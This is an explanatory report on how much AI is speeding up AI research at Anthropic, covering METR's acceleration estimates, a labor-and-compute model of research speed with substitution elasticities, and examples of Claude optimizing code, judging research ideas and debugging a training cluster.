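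The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This difference might arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

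Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

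The acceleration itself is more certain than how much of it came from AI. METR guesses that AI contributed about 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic was also buying far more computing power during the same period.

### A simple model of research

To separate the two causes, people in this debate often use a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggested:

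speed of progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1, so a value of 10 means ten times the starting amount. The exponents are rough guesses at how much each input matters.

If AI increases a company's research labor tenfold while its computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If computing also triples, which is Kwa's figure for current annual growth, progress speeds up by another factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, for a total of 5.8. With ten times the labor, progress becomes ten times as fast only if computing also grows tenfold. Without more computing, the company would need about 66 times its original labor to reach that speed.

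Kwa uses the formula to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code speeds up its research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Raising that to the power of 0.55 gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. The figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody much needed. It could be higher if AI also helps researchers with other work.

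The same formula is a reason to doubt METR's 80%. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If labor and compute both double, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms). Some of the extra labor may come from hiring rather than from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half once the extra computing power is counted.

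Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that purchase. But the company still has to pay for the chips, so how credit is assigned doesn't change the cost of research.

The formula also leaves out that research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. A company might need more labor and computing every year just to keep progressing at the same speed.

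### Can labor replace computing?

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing. A more general version lets this vary:

speed of progress = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches that of the simpler formula. Kwa applies this version to coding and other research work, with butter and margarine as an example of things that replace each other easily, and left and right shoes as an example of things that don't. Applied to labor and compute, it gives these speedups:

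| Change | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labor, same compute | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times the labor, same compute | 35 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 times the labor, 3 times the compute | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When labor can't easily replace computing, even unlimited labor would speed up research by only about 2.2 times. The assumed value of σ, which measures how easily labor can replace computing, matters much less if computing grows too.

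The value of σ also determines how a company divides its research budget. Suppose a company spends 45% of that budget on computing, labor becomes ten times cheaper, and the company adjusts its spending to get the most progress per dollar. Under Greenblatt's formula, computing stays at 45%, because the company buys ten times as much labor with the same money. If σ is 0.5, computing rises to 72% of the budget. If σ is 2, it falls to 8%, though much of the money for labor would then pay for AI agents, which also run on chips.

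One way to replace computing with labor is to make an experiment's code faster, so that it needs fewer chip-hours. Claude is already very good at this. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Most real training code has less room for improvement, because engineers have already worked on it.

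Better judgment about which ideas to test also saves computing. If each test costs $1 million and one idea in twenty works, finding a successful idea costs $20 million on average. A researcher who chose better ideas, so that one in ten worked, would cut that to $10 million, while an AI that produced many weaker ideas, of which one in forty worked, would raise it to $40 million.

Claude's judgment is improving but still seems worse than a good researcher's. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the test covered only bad choices by researchers, these figures don't show that Claude's judgment is better overall.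 Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies scaling, said that Mythos was still "not as good as your average researcher" in its taste for research, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Asked which average he meant, he said perhaps the average at Anthropic.

More research effort may not be able to replace computing power, because some questions can only be answered by running a large experiment. Many past innovations took little computing to discover, but researchers could not have learned how far the Transformer would outperform older designs at scale just by thinking harder about small models.

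One of Anthropic's own projects supports both arguments. The company had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On its scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Cheap labor and a little computing were enough to find a method that worked on small models, but it took a larger test to show the method's limits.

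CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University thought AI could dramatically accelerate research, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's findings weaken the second view, but they don't show how easily labor can replace computing, because Anthropic was increasing both.

The companies' purchases suggest that they don't expect cheap research labor to replace chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has kept rising steeply, although most of its 2026 models took relatively little computing to train. Part of that money pays for serving customers, but the increase is also consistent with Anthropic using cheaper research labor to run more experiments. If so, final training runs could become a smaller share of its development compute, even as research gets more productive.

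### Can AI carry out known methods by itself?

AI could also reduce the work that remains after a breakthrough, when a company has to turn a known method into a working training run. In 2025 AI agents were poor at this. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published that year by a team that included Meta researchers, took 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun contest. In each, an agent received the code behind one record and had to match the improvement in the next. The agents struggled even when the researchers gave them detailed descriptions of the improvement.

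Agents have improved a great deal since then. In CORE-Bench, another test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later. This test is easier than the speedrun tasks because the model doesn't have to write the method itself. But agents have also moved from copying speedrun records to helping set them. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 analysis that separates the agents' contributions from people's, and the improvements behind the last nanochat record also came from an AI system.

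AI models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. A later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

AI can also help with problems in large training runs that small benchmarks don't contain. When a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says an engineer would normally need two or three days. Such help can be worth far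 more than the engineer's salary. If 50,000 chips at $2 an hour sat idle for two days, the company would lose $4.8 million.

An engineer still had to notice the problem and decide to give Claude access, and none of the work in Anthropic's index was fully autonomous. AI agents can now do much of the engineering for a small rebuild, where the recipe is public and a failed run costs little. A mistake in a frontier run could waste weeks on tens of thousands of chips, so a company has good reason to keep people in charge even if the agents usually succeed.

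Cheaper engineering should help followers, who can pay for access to public models and use them to work out details that the leaders never published. But leaders can use their best models before anyone else. Mink argues that this head start could compound if those models help build their successors, although nobody has measured how large the effect is. Followers would also have to pay for the agents. If 100 researchers each used $7,000 worth of agents per working day at customer prices, the total would be $175 million a year, more than MiniMax spent on all its development compute in the year to September 2025.
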